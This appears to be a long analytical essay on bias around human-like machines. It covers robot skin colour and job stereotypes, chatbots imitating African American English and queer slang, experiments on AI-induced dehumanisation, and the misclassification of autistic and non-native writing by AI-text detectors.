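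Customers usually pick a companion chatbot's gender, but the company decides what to sell, such as Replika's paid girlfriends and wives. The HumT scores for femininity and status suggest that people can also associate women with service when a chatbot has no voice or name. A company could therefore remove the female voice but leave a deferential manner that people still associate with women.

### Which robot for which job

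Jobs have racial associations as well. *From Human Bias to Robot Choice* (He, Zhang and Barfield, 2025) asked 421 Americans to pick a robot for each of four workplaces. The participants were Asian, Black, Latino and white in about equal numbers. They chose from six robots that differed only in color: four human skin tones, silver and teal.

| Workplace | Chose the lightest skin tone | Chose the darkest skin tone | Chose silver or teal |
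|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 27.9% | 4.3% | 45.1% |
| Home tutoring | 23.5% | 6.7% | 55.1% |
| Construction site | 8.8% | 19.0% | 52.5% |
| Sports field | 8.1% | 20.0% | 48.7% |

Participants matched the robots to the stereotypes for each job. White people's preference for robots that looked like them in the best jobs doesn't fully explain this, because white participants chose the lightest robot for the hospital only 17.1 percent of the time, less often than any other group. Asian participants chose it 37.9 percent of the time. Each group had only about a hundred people, so the overall pattern matters more than the exact figures.

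In a second experiment, 617 other people first saw a human professional in each workplace. Some saw someone whose race fit the stereotype, such as a white hospital worker, and others saw someone whose race didn't, such as a Latino hospital worker. The odds of choosing a robot that matched the professional were 5.93 times higher when the race fit the stereotype. That figure exaggerates the influence of the pictures, because a robot matching the white hospital worker was already the more likely choice. People in the first experiment, who saw no pictures of professionals, had chosen the lightest robot for the hospital more than three times as often as the brown one.

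He and colleagues worry that robots could end up assigned to jobs by color, with light ones in prestigious work and dark ones in manual labor. Their results make that plausible if buyers get to choose the color. The results don't show that anyone who picks a light robot for a hospital would turn down a Black nurse, or that seeing such robots would discourage a Black student from becoming one.

### Sparrow's dilemma

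Sparrow thinks designers of humanoid robots face a bad choice. Continuing to make white robots implies that the normal human body is white, but making Black or brown robots produces machines that look like people of color and exist to obey, like Westinghouse's early robot Rastus.

In *Do robots have race?*, Sparrow (2019) describes modern robots as having white bodies and servile souls, and suggests that people may associate the servility with Black or brown workers. If so, a white plastic butler could bring to mind a Black servant. Sparrow says that only research can show whether this association is stronger than the one between white bodies and white people.

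The first half of the dilemma depends on people seeing a white machine as a white person. In Addison and colleagues' experiments, about two-thirds of participants called the light robot white, but the researchers had colored it with a white woman's skin tone. Most robots on the market are glossy white plastic, and the experiments don't show what race, if any, people assign to them.

The second half assumes that the robot is a servant. Sparrow argues that robots are essentially slaves because they do what people tell them to. But a robot that examines patients or corrects homework also tells people what to do, and few patients would think of it as their slave. Designers could therefore give dark-skinned robots roles with authority. In the interview in ISPR's *Study* (2018), Bartneck also called for more diversity in social robot design. Sparrow accepts that diversity may be necessary but warns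 that matters would get worse if robot teachers were always white and shoeshine robots always Black.

He and colleagues' results suggest that customers would ask for this. If a manufacturer offered every robot in every color, hospitals might order light ones and construction firms dark ones, and the manufacturer could say it had only given people a choice. It would have to assign the colors itself to prevent this pattern.

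Sparrow prefers robots to which people struggle to assign a race. They could be blue or green. Buyers seem willing to accept such colors, since about half of the choices in the first experiment by He and colleagues were silver or teal. But He and colleagues did not establish whether people saw those robots as having no race. Sparrow suspects that silver robots might still count as white, and that a servant robot of any color might count as Black or brown.

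The other option is to stop making robots look like people. But a human shape suits homes built for humans and lets a robot communicate through gestures. Autistic users who prefer plainer machines may not miss these advantages. Even so, a less human shape may not be enough. The robots in He and colleagues' first experiment ranged from limbless machines to full human figures, and the researchers found no significant effect of human-likeness on the color people chose. People may associate brown with construction work even when a robot has no arms.

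### When a machine talks like its users

A robot can be given a color that no person has, such as green, but a chatbot has to use some variety of a language, and each variety is associated with particular groups of people. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond when a chatbot uses their own variety. They recruited 498 Black Americans who speak African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ people who know queer slang, which comes largely from drag and ballroom culture.

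Each participant watched two short videos and answered hard questions about small details, such as the color of a woman's watch. An AI agent offered help with every question. After one video it used standard American English, and after the other it used African American English or queer slang. Participants could accept the help or choose "I'll figure it out myself." The offers were friendly and moderately confident but didn't include an answer, so participants could judge the agent only by how it talked.

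Speakers of African American English accepted help slightly more often from the standard English agent, by about an eighth of a standard deviation. They also trusted it more and found it more satisfying and less frustrating, each by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and they clearly preferred it when they had to choose between the two agents. Queer slang users also found the standard English agent less frustrating, but the slang agent gave them a stronger sense of being with someone, and overall they preferred neither. The paper's abstract suggests that both groups relied more on standard English, but the difference was not statistically significant among queer slang users.

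These figures leave out about a fifth of the African American English speakers and a sixth of the queer slang users, who did not recognize the agent's language as the intended variety. Some of them may have found the imitation especially poor, so the full group may have disliked it more than the results suggest.

Participants had different reasons for disliking the imitation. One Black participant said it sounded "like a joke." Another objected to an AI using such language, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. A third thought the agent didn't "know how to speak proper English," a common prejudice against the dialect, here expressed by someone who speaks it. A fourth said the standard English agent sounded "normal and like an actual AI." This participant heard standard English as the normal speech of a machine, which complicates the idea that a default voice defines what is human.

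Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, reached a more favorable result. They had 228 Black Americans rate passages in African American English without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. The raters found the models' writing as authentic as transcripts of real speech, and neither mocking nor offensive. The models were continuing things real people had said, whereas Basoah and colleagues had GPT-4 translate stock phrases like "I'd be happy to help". Participants in the video task described earlier also knew they were dealing with an AI, and people may hear mockery in a machine's sentence that they would accept from a stranger.

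Sandoval and colleagues also surveyed 104 Black Americans about when they would want a model to use African American English. Respondents mostly wanted standard English for formal matters such as email. They were more open to the dialect in casual settings, and many wanted to be able to switch it on themselves. People may also want a system to understand the dialect without wanting it to use the dialect. Sandoval and colleagues cite a 2020 test in which speech recognition systems from companies including Apple, Amazon and Google got 35 percent of Black speakers' words wrong, compared with 19 percent of white speakers' words.

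Both studies measure what speakers of the dialect think of a machine. Neither examines how employers or teachers who don't speak the dialect respond to someone who does after hearing a bad imitation of it.

### Imitation by outsiders

In January 2025, Instagram users found an account for Liv, an AI character created by Meta, whose profile described it as a Black queer mother of two. When the *Washington Post* columnist Karen Attiah asked Liv who had made it, it said the team included no Black people. Meta then removed the account. Liv's answer is poor evidence about Meta's staff, because a language model can easily invent such details. But Meta itself created the profile, which described an invented life.

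People can object to a character like Liv on two separate grounds. One is that outsiders made it, which Meta could address by hiring Black queer women to write it and giving them a real say. The other is that no machine can belong to the group, whoever builds it. Basoah and colleagues suggest that this second objection may explain their results, since people link a dialect to an identity that a language model cannot have. Many of the researchers speak African American English or use queer slang themselves, but their agents still drew complaints of mockery.

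Their queer slang agent also shows how imitation can make members of a group seem more alike than they are. There was no modern collection of queer slang to draw on, so the researchers had GPT-4 imitate a few celebrities, including the drag performer RuPaul. One participant enjoyed "being called diva!", but another complained that even people who use the slang "don't talk like that constantly."

Portraying a group's members as all alike harms some groups more than others. In *Race and AI*, Cave and Dihal argue that audiences treat a white character as an individual and a character of color as a representative of a whole race. If they are right, users will see a dull white chatbot as merely dull, but will take the chatbot Liv to represent Black queer mothers in general. This problem doesn't arise when users switch on a dialect for their own text messages, because they already know that its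 speakers are not all the same.

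## How human-like machines change the way people see other people

Most of the experiments on robots' color and chatbots' dialect measured how people respond to machines. A few psychologists have tested whether machines also change how people see one another, and their results seem to conflict. In some experiments, a machine that appeared to have feelings made people see others as slightly less human. In others, thinking about robot workers made people less prejudiced.

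### Assimilation and contrast

Both results could be right, because comparing two things can move judgments of them closer together (assimilation) or further apart (contrast). *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) cites earlier research in which people who had compared themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda rated themselves as more athletic, while those who had compared themselves with Michael Jordan rated themselves as less athletic.

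The psychologists Herbert Bless and Norbert Schwarz explain the difference by how people use the example. If it seems typical and moderate, people include it in their picture of what they are judging, and their judgment moves toward it. If it seems extreme, they leave it out of that picture and compare against it, and their judgment moves away from it.

To see what this predicts for machines, suppose that people rate humans at 80 on a scale of humanness when they aren't thinking about machines, and that they rate a particular machine at M. A simple formula covers both effects:

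rating of humans = 80 − w × (80 − M)

The weight w is positive if people include the machine in their idea of what humans are like, negative if they compare humans against it, and zero if they ignore it. Suppose humans rate 80 and a cold machine rates 30. If people ignore the machine, the rating of humans stays at 80. A machine that seems to have feelings rates 40. If people include it with a weight of 0.1, the rating of humans falls to 80 − 0.1 × 40 = 76. If they compare humans against it, with a weight of −0.1, the rating rises to 84.

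The machine's feelings lower the rating of humans here only because they lead people to count the machine when they judge humans. If both machines had a weight of 0.1, the cold one would lower the rating to 75 and the warm one only to 76. Kim and McGill's explanation therefore works only if feelings make a machine seem relevant to judging humans and the machine still seems clearly less human than a person.

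### Machines that seem to have feelings

Kim and McGill ran five main experiments and three supplementary ones, which they describe in a *Methodological Details Appendix*. All the experiments were online. In the table, d is the difference between the two groups, measured in standard deviations.

| Study | Participants | Machine (more human-like vs. less) | Measure | Result (more vs. less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
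| 1 | 195 | Robot dancing vs. doing parkour | Support for harsh working conditions, 1–7 | 3.04 vs. 2.64 (d = 0.38) |
| 2 | 451 | Same videos, ordinary abilities | Dehumanization of a stranger, 1–7 | 3.32 vs. 2.99 (d = 0.32) |
| 2 | (same study) | Same videos, superhuman vision | Dehumanization of a stranger, 1–7 | 2.83 vs. 3.16 (d = −0.37) |
| 3 | 651 | AI therapist vs. survey tool | Dehumanization of a stranger, 1–7 | 3.12 vs. 2.86 (d = 0.21) |
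| 4 | 280 | AI that understands emotions vs. AI that can't | Chose an Amazon gift card | 65% vs. 52% |
| 5 | 331 | Assistant that adapts to moods vs. one that writes summaries | Donated a bonus to help staff | 37% vs. 50% |
| A | 202 | Exercise mirror that encourages vs. one that measures | Support for harsh working conditions, 1–7 | 2.89 vs. 2.46 (d = 0.40) |
| B | 127 | AI that offers emotional support vs. AI that can't feel | Chose an Amazon gift card | 93% vs. 74% |
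| C | 844 | Shopping AI with a mascot and chat vs. menus | Points donated to charity, of 5,000 | 1,318 vs. 1,716 (d = 0.23) |

In Study 1, participants watched a video of the humanoid robot Atlas and then judged three company proposals: replacing factory workers' lunches with meal shakes, housing workers in stacked sleeping capsules, and making warehouse workers wear wristbands that track their every movement. People who had seen the robot dance were more favorable than those who had not, though both groups opposed the proposals on average. The difference for the wristband proposal on its own was not statistically significant. Seeing the robot dance did not make people feel more eager for power or less positive about humans in general, so Kim and McGill reject the idea that participants felt threatened and treated the workers more harshly as a result.

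Participants thought the dancing robot had little capacity for feeling, rating it 1.76 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.45 for the robot doing parkour. It is surprising that such a small difference would affect opinions of worker housing. Study A had nearly the same result with a different product, which makes a fluke less likely, but no independent team seems to have repeated any of these experiments.

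Study 2 measured dehumanization directly. After the video, participants imagined a random stranger and rated statements about that person, such as that he or she would be "mechanical and cold, like a robot." The dancing robot led to more dehumanization when participants read that it had ordinary abilities. When they read that it could also see infrared and X-rays and look through thick walls, the effect reversed, as the theory of contrast predicts. In a separate test, people credited the robot with about as much mind whether or not it had this vision, so they apparently still saw a mind in it but no longer thought that mind comparable to a human one. The reversal also counts against the idea that people look down on humans because machines outperform them, since the robot with superhuman vision should then have increased dehumanization further.

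The effect disappeared among participants in Study 3 who read about a program that analyzes brain scans and recommends treatment. They thought it could reason better than the survey tool but not that it could feel more, and they rated strangers about the same as the survey tool group did (2.92 and 2.86). The AI therapist, by contrast, increased mechanistic dehumanization but had no significant effect on the animalistic kind. In Study C, a mascot with eyes and limbs made no significant difference to donations on a shopping site without AI.

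In Studies 4 and 5, Kim and McGill asked participants to rate machines and people on the same scale, from 0 for an object with no intelligence to 100 for a mature human. In Study 4, participants who read about AI's emotional skills rated AI at 40.9, compared with 26.6 among those who read about its emotional limits. They also rated a random stranger lower, at 77.8 compared with 83.4. The gap between AI and the stranger was about 20 points smaller, and AI's higher rating accounted for 14 of those points. In Study 5, the rating of a customer service operator fell from 88.3 to 83.7. Participants still rated people far above machines.

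Participants in Study 4 then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose whether they would want a $25 Amazon or Costco gift card if they won a lottery. Kim and McGill treat choosing Amazon as a sign of indifference to its workers. But an enthusiastic article about AI could also make readers like a technology company more. In Study 5, participants decided whether to donate a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for customer service staff, which is a less ambiguous measure.

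Study 4 also had no neutral group. The comparison group read that AI lacks "intrinsic human empathy and intuition," and this praise may have raised their opinion of humans. Study B offers a hint that it did. Of 40 people in a pretest who read about Amazon's warehouses but not about AI, 80 percent chose the Amazon card, compared with 74 percent of those who read about unfeeling AI and 93 percent of those who read about emotional AI. With only 40 people the 80 percent figure is rough, but contrast in the unfeeling-AI group and assimilation in the emotional-AI group would produce this pattern.

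Participants in the eight experiments watched a video or read a description instead of talking to a machine. They answered questions straight afterward, so the results show a brief shift in opinion. Kim and McGill measured views of people in general and of employees, not of groups historically treated as less than human. The article on emotional AI in Study 4 included praise for robots that help autistic children learn social cues, but Kim and McGill didn't ask participants what they thought of autistic children.

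### Robots as the outsiders

The experiments that did include questions about such groups found an improvement. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) starts from the fact that people are kinder to members of their own group, and that whom they count as members can expand. A Christian and a Muslim have different beliefs, but compared with a robot, they are alike in being flesh and blood. The paper reports six studies with 3,312 participants (the six samples add up to 3,022, so the total may include a pilot). It estimates that prejudice fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average, similar in size to Kim and McGill's effects.

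The most convincing study had 729 people act as treasurer of an imaginary community. They looked at photographs of the members and gave each member a bonus from a budget that averaged $100 per person. When all the members were human, white participants gave Black and Asian members $4.37 less than white members. When about a quarter were robots, the gap was $1.50, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The gap closed more clearly for Black members than for Asian members, whose gap was smaller to begin with.

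Other studies in the set are weaker. In one, 599 people rated how they would feel about an immigrant, or someone of a different race, religion or sexual orientation, as a doctor, politician or spouse for their child. Those who also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" gave the humans 7.7 more points out of 100. But nobody rated members of their own group, so the comparison with a robot may have raised ratings of all humans without narrowing the gap between groups.

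Another study compared 323 people who had read either an article saying that robots were taking over human jobs or one saying that this was a myth. Those who read the first were slightly more willing to live near other groups than those who read the second, but there was no neutral article, so it is impossible to tell which one changed people's minds. In a third study, people who were more anxious about robots were less anxious about other groups. Part of that analysis subtracted each person's average rating from their answers, which tends to create a negative relationship, since anyone who rates robots above their average has to rate something else below it.

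The last two studies tested whether a sense of common humanity explains the effect. In the first, people who wrote about the growing robot workforce identified with one more group, out of twelve, than people who wrote about breakfast or an anxious moment, but their overall prejudice was no lower. In the final study, prejudice was lower, and to a similar degree among white, Black and Hispanic participants. But participants in that study were asked to consider how they might feel about other humans as robots spread, which comes close to suggesting the answer.

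Outside the laboratory, Jackson and colleagues found the reverse. Over 42 years in 37 nations, prejudice increased more where automation advanced fastest, and rising unemployment explained part of the relationship. They propose that people who picture robots as a separate group feel closer to other humans, while people who experience automation as lost jobs see other humans as competitors. Someone who loses work to a self-checkout machine, for example, may well blame immigrants. Comparing countries can't prove this, because those that automate quickly differ from others in many ways.

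These findings are easier to reconcile with Kim and McGill's than they seem. Jackson and colleagues presented robots as a rival group, which encourages people to contrast humans with robots, while Kim and McGill mostly presented machines that resembled people. The two teams also measured different things. Suppose people rate the humanness of their own group at 84 and another group at 78, and a machine lowers these ratings to 79 and 76. Both groups now seem less human, as Kim and McGill predict, and the gap between them has halved, as Jackson and colleagues predict. Both the smaller gap and the lower rating matter for a group that already ranks low.

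Longer studies of chatbot users have not settled the question because they measured other things, such as users' relationships and desire for social contact. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who talked to a companion chatbot every day for 21 days reported wanting more contact with other people over the first two weeks. Those who attributed more human qualities to the chatbot were more likely to report that it had affected their relationships with family and friends. The researchers suspect that habits people practice with a chatbot carry over to humans. But the effect on relationships was self-reported and not necessarily bad.

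Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks. Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialized less with real people. Lonely people may use chatbots more to begin with, and people can see their friends less often without valuing them less. A study of dehumanization would have to measure how the same users judge strangers, and preferably particular groups, before and after weeks of talking to a chatbot.

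### If feeling becomes the mark of the human

Machines may also change which traits people consider human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) describes experiments that the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published in 2023. The two listed ten attributes that people share with AI, such as using logic and language, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as humor, love, morality and having relationships. About 800 people then read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human.

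People who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. Santoro and Monin had also expected them to rate logic and the other attributes shared with AI as less essential, but those ratings did not fall. In later experiments, telling people that AI was improving was enough to raise their ratings of the distinctively human attributes.

In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) told some participants that systems like ChatGPT plan, communicate and think remarkably well, and told others that robots were still in their infancy. The first group rated these abilities as less essential to humans, at 4.65 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.20 for the second. In a second experiment, participants who read about capable robots also felt more strongly that the line between humans and machines was blurring.

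However, Xu and colleagues asked whether each ability was more essential "for humans versus robots." Someone who has just read that robots plan well could reasonably move planning toward the robots' end of the scale without thinking it less important for humans. Santoro and Monin did not ask people to compare humans with robots, so their result is better evidence of what people think being human requires.

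Santoro and Monin's participants gave more weight to feeling as a test of humanity and as much weight to reason as before, so a person now has to pass both tests. That is bad news for some people, such as the peoples whom Europeans once dismissed as lacking reason, who might have gained something if feeling had replaced reason.

People whom others already see as unemotional are likely to lose out. They include many autistic people, people with Parkinson's disease, which can stiffen the face, and call center agents who have to stick to a script. Makers of human-like AI have linked text-based communication with robots, which Rizvi and colleagues call "an explicit dehumanization of neurodivergence." That phrase is too strong for a complaint about a chatbot. But if warmth starts to count for more, anyone who makes the same link when judging people will think less of those who prefer text.

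Autistic people have humor, beliefs, love and relationships, so giving these traits more weight would harm them only if observers also failed to recognize the traits. Observers would have to mistake an unexpressive face or a flat voice for evidence of a lack of feeling. Santoro and Monin did not ask participants to judge any particular group, so they did not test whether reading about AI makes this mistake more common or more harmful.

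The new standard could matter soonest at work. Monin told Simmons that he expects employers to look increasingly for interpersonal skills. That could mean more respect and better pay for teachers and caregivers. It could also hurt applicants who make little eye contact, if interviewers mistake eye contact for warmth.

The shift may not last. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that they gathered their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They wonder whether people who use such systems every day still feel threatened by them. Chatbots now joke and console, so people may come to see humor and sympathy as traits that machines share. People would then need another way to distinguish humans from machines, perhaps having a body or a childhood. Those criteria would be much fairer to people with flat voices.

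### From seeing less humanity to causing harm

Critics of human-like machines usually assume that people who see others as less human will treat them worse. Kim and McGill tested this with a statistical model of Study 4. In the model, reading about emotional AI makes machines seem more human, which makes strangers seem less human, which makes people more likely to choose the Amazon card. This chain was statistically significant but weak, accounting for about 8 percent of the total effect of reading the article (an estimated 0.04 out of 0.51). In Study 5, it accounted for about 6 percent of the effect on donations. Most of the change in behavior must have come about in some other way.

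The model also can't show that thinking little of strangers makes people less generous. Kim and McGill randomly assigned the articles but not people's views of strangers, so those who think little of strangers may be less generous for other reasons.

The philosopher Kate Manne and the psychologist Harriet Over dispute the assumption more generally, arguing that cruelty often presupposes its victims' humanity. Humiliating people makes sense only if they can feel shame, and taking revenge only if they are responsible for what they did. Someone who really saw a victim as a machine might use, neglect or discard them, but would have no reason to gloat.

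The people who assigned a female gender to a genderless machine apparently did so because an insult works better on something that resembles a person, which gives Manne and Over some support. Ivar Lovaas's behavior is harder for everyone to explain, because he did not count autistic children as people in the psychological sense, yet hit one of them as he would have hit his own child.

The order of events is another problem, because a survey that finds both prejudice and mistreatment in the same people doesn't show which came first. Kim and McGill cite research in which people saw members of another group as less human when they learned that their own group was responsible for killing them. In that case, dehumanization came after the killing and served as an excuse for it.

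Defenders of the link can reply that Manne and Over's argument concerns cruelty, and a lot of harm involves none. A 2017 study by Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, which Kim and McGill also cite, found that dehumanization increases instrumental violence (hurting someone to gain something) but not moral violence (hurting someone who seems to deserve it). All of Kim and McGill's outcomes are on the instrumental side. Neither a manager who approves meal shakes to make a factory productive nor a person who keeps a 25-cent bonus wants anyone to suffer.

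But Kim and McGill describe another study in which price-conscious customers saw less humanity in service workers and punished them more harshly for bad service. Punishing bad service is a moral reaction, so by the reasoning of Rai and colleagues, dehumanization should not have made it harsher.

Mind perception offers a possible explanation. A customer who sees a worker as able to act but not to feel could blame the worker for the mistake without worrying much about how the punishment will hurt. This would also explain why some abusers insist on their victims' guilt while dismissing their pain. The explanation remains a conjecture until someone measures both judgments in the same customers.

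If it is right, people whom others call robotic are most at risk from those who don't mean to hurt them. A teacher who likes an autistic pupil may still leave the pupil in a noisy room because the pupil's face shows no distress. Classmates who mock the pupil already know that it hurts, so making chatbots less human-like would probably not stop them.

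## When people must prove that they are not machines

In July 2023 Rua Williams, an autistic assistant professor at Purdue University, got an email from someone who wanted to deal with a human instead of an AI. The sender called Williams's last message "clever" but complained that it "significantly lacks warmth." Williams replied, "It's not an AI. I'm just Autistic," according to the Daily Dot, and added that they would see the sender the following Friday.

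Williams had written *I, Misfit*, about the robots that teach autistic children social norms, and knew the stereotype well. When Williams posted the exchange online, other people replied that they also get accused of sounding robotic. One, who has an anxiety disorder, explained that they stick to things they know will go over okay.

A few years earlier, the sender would have had no reason to ask, because a fluent email about a particular matter was enough to show that a person had written it. Now that machines write such emails too, readers look for other signs of a human author, and those who rely on warmth will question only the people who write without it. Williams had to do the convincing, which is the machine's task in the Turing test, and ended up disclosing a diagnosis in the process. The disclosure proved nothing, since a chatbot could have typed the same sentence, and only the meeting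 on Friday could settle the matter.

### How a detector scores a text

Many institutions rely on AI-text detectors, which are software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which two-thirds of American teachers said they used one regularly. The detector gives each text a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more machine-written text but also produces more false positives, which are flagged texts that a person wrote.

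Many detectors rely on how predictable the words are. A language model reads the text and gives each word a probability, based on the words before it. Perplexity summarizes these probabilities:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ] )

Here n is the number of words and p is the probability of each one. If every word had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely words each time. If each probability were one in fifty, the perplexity would be 50. Language models tend to produce likely words, so their text usually has low perplexity, and a simple detector flags any text that does. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist, told Education Week (2023) that common, generic words lower perplexity even when a person chose them. Someone who sticks to phrases that other people accept is choosing such words.

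The flaw in this method is that it considers how likely a machine is to write a sentence, but not how likely a person is to write it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine and a lawyer would each produce a certain formal sentence 8 times in a million. The sentence is then no evidence either way. A chatty sentence that a machine would produce once in a million and a teenager 4 times is evidence that the teenager wrote it. A detector that uses only the machine's rates compares 8 with 1 and flags the lawyer. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, describes this as dropping the denominator of a likelihood ratio, and shows that restoring it removes the bias against formal writing in scores of this kind.

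Other detectors are trained on examples of human and machine writing, so in principle they could learn a better signal than predictability. Smirnov argues that they mostly don't, at least when they have to recognize text from models they weren't trained on. When Smirnov made a language model choose less likely words, a trained detector missed 86 of 100 texts it had previously caught. Correcting the grammar of essays by non-native speakers made the detector rate them as more machine-like, raising their scores by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. At its default threshold, the same detector flagged 70 percent of formal essays by native-speaking students.

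Smirnov concludes that the harm falls on formal prose and not on non-native or dialect English, which the detectors could separate from machine text fairly well. By contrast, *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for detector bias, reports worse results for dialect and informal English. However, it mainly measured recall, the share of texts of a given kind that a detector recognizes, which differs from the rate of false accusations.

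### From seven detectors in 2023 to the current ones

The claim that AI-text detectors discriminate goes back mainly to *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), by Liang, Zou and colleagues. They ran seven popular detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors misclassified more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, but almost none of the eighth-graders' essays. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts that when the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' word choices sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. Non-native writers who had written their own essays could therefore reduce their risk of being flagged by having ChatGPT revise them. Simplifying the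 eighth-graders' vocabulary made the detectors flag more of their essays.

The same explanation fits both this result and Smirnov's seemingly contradictory result for grammar corrections. A richer vocabulary makes a text harder to predict, while correct grammar makes it easier to predict.

The 2023 study was small, and it compared people taking a language exam with children in another country writing on other topics. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, taking length and perplexity into account. It found no meaningful bias for most combinations of detector and group, and the biases it did find went in both directions. English learners were the main exception. Most detectors gave their essays higher scores, and non-white English learners fared worse than white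 ones. Most detectors flagged poorer students less often than richer ones. The most accurate detector, Desklib, also had the smallest gap in average scores between English learners and everyone else, at 0.001. Several of the others did worse than chance at telling people from machines, so their biases may reflect bad software more than a problem with detection in general.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 academic documents by non-native speakers with professionally edited versions of the same documents. On the documents from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rates of 13 publicly available detectors ranged from 0 to 100 percent. A detector that flags everything has a useless threshold and is not biased against any particular group. The effect of editing is more informative. Although the author and content stayed the same, editing lowered one detector's false-positive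 rate from 16.7 to 7.6 percent and raised another's from 25.2 to 31.6 percent. The study has no native writers for comparison, and one of its authors works for the editing company, but neither fact explains why the same editing had opposite effects on the two detectors.

Commercial detectors do much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them on 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, from novels to résumés. None flagged more than 2.4 percent as AI-written in any genre, and the best, Pangram, stayed below 1 percent. The researchers had tuned each threshold on the same texts, which favored the detectors. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions available in June 2026 at their default settings on 495 passages by established authors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19, nearly all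 of them fiction.

| Test | Human texts | Detectors | Flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Academic documents by non-native speakers | 13 public | 0 to 100% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Six everyday genres | 1 open-source | 31 to 78%, by genre |
| Jabarian and Imas | Six everyday genres | 3 commercial | 0 to 2.4%, by genre |
| Epoch AI | Blogs, fiction and science | 3 commercial | 0%, 0% and 3.8% |

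A detector that flags none of 495 independent passages could still have a true error rate as high as about 0.6 percent (roughly 3 divided by 495). Neither test of commercial products reported results by group, and published authors are not the people teachers usually accuse.

The best evidence that a current detector treats English learners fairly comes from GPTZero, a company that sells one. It says its latest version flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays from the 2023 study and had no false positives in a large set of student essays that includes English learners' work. The TOEFL essays have been a famous test case for three years, so any developer would make sure to get them right. But the claim is plausible given Epoch AI's results. GPTZero still uses perplexity, so a detector can evidently use predictability without flagging everyone who writes predictably. Pangram's makers say they repeatedly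 retrain it on human texts that are easy to mistake for AI. This resembles the only remedy that worked in Smirnov's tests, training a detector on formal human writing.

Detectors no longer generally flag most non-native writers, but whichever free tool a teacher finds online may still do so. Error rates also depend on the kind of text. OpenAI's 2019 detector flagged 93 percent of the academic documents in the study by Park and colleagues, but Chambers and Kelley found that it flagged fewer than 2 percent of Reddit posts.

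### Two groups of a thousand honest writers

Many autistic people suspect that detectors flag their writing as machine-written more often than other people's. Chambers and Kelley tested this by running about 60,000 Reddit posts through the OpenAI detector. It flagged 1.9 percent of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5 percent of posts from similar general forums.

Suppose these false-positive rates apply to two groups of 1,000 students, none of whom uses AI. If each student submits one essay, 19 students in the first group and 15 in the second are falsely accused. The number grows over a degree. For a student who submits 20 essays, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − (1 − r)²⁰, where r is the false-positive rate for a single essay.

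| | Likely autistic | General |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Accused over one essay | 19 | 15 |
| Accused at least once in 20 essays | 319 | 261 |

The last row assumes that errors are random. If a person's writing style causes them, fewer students would be accused, but the same students would be accused repeatedly, and a second accusation would seem to confirm the first.

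A teacher also has to know what share of the accused students are innocent. If each group also included 50 students who did use AI, and the detector caught 45 of them on a given essay, the innocent would make up 19 of the 64 accused students in the first group (30 percent) and 15 of 60 in the second (25 percent). If very few students used AI, most accusations would be false.

The difference between the groups is modest, and the evidence for it is limited. Chambers and Kelley used one old detector and inferred who was autistic from the forum each person posted in. They can't be certain that people wrote all the posts. When they cut every post to 300 words, though, the gap grew slightly, to 1.7 percent versus 1.2 percent. The posts from autistic forums did not have lower perplexity, so the usual explanation for bias against non-native writers doesn't seem to apply. Clinical manuals describe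 autistic language as repetitive and formal, but other research describes it as unusually inventive, and these tendencies may cancel out.

Most of the harm in both groups comes from the false-positive rate they share. Closing the gap would spare 4 out of 1,000 students in the group with the higher rate, while a detector with a rate of 0.1 percent would spare 18 in that group and 14 in the other. Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions first set a cap on false positives and then choose a threshold to fit it. A cap that applied only to the average could still allow a much higher rate in one group. Under a cap of 0.5 percent, a school could falsely accuse 50 of 10,000 honest writers, and 30 of those 50 could belong to a minority of 1,000. The rate would then be 3 percent for the minority and about 0.2 percent for everyone else.

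### When people do the suspecting

People can accuse a writer of being a machine without using software. The person who wrote to Williams went by tone, and most people are bad at this. When Stowe and colleagues asked experts whether student essays were written by a person or a machine, their accuracy was between 45 and 53 percent, about the same as chance. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a Japanese survey in which participants recognized human writing as human only 31.5 percent of the time. Practice helps a great deal. The same paper cites a study in which five people who used language models every day made only one error on 300 articles.

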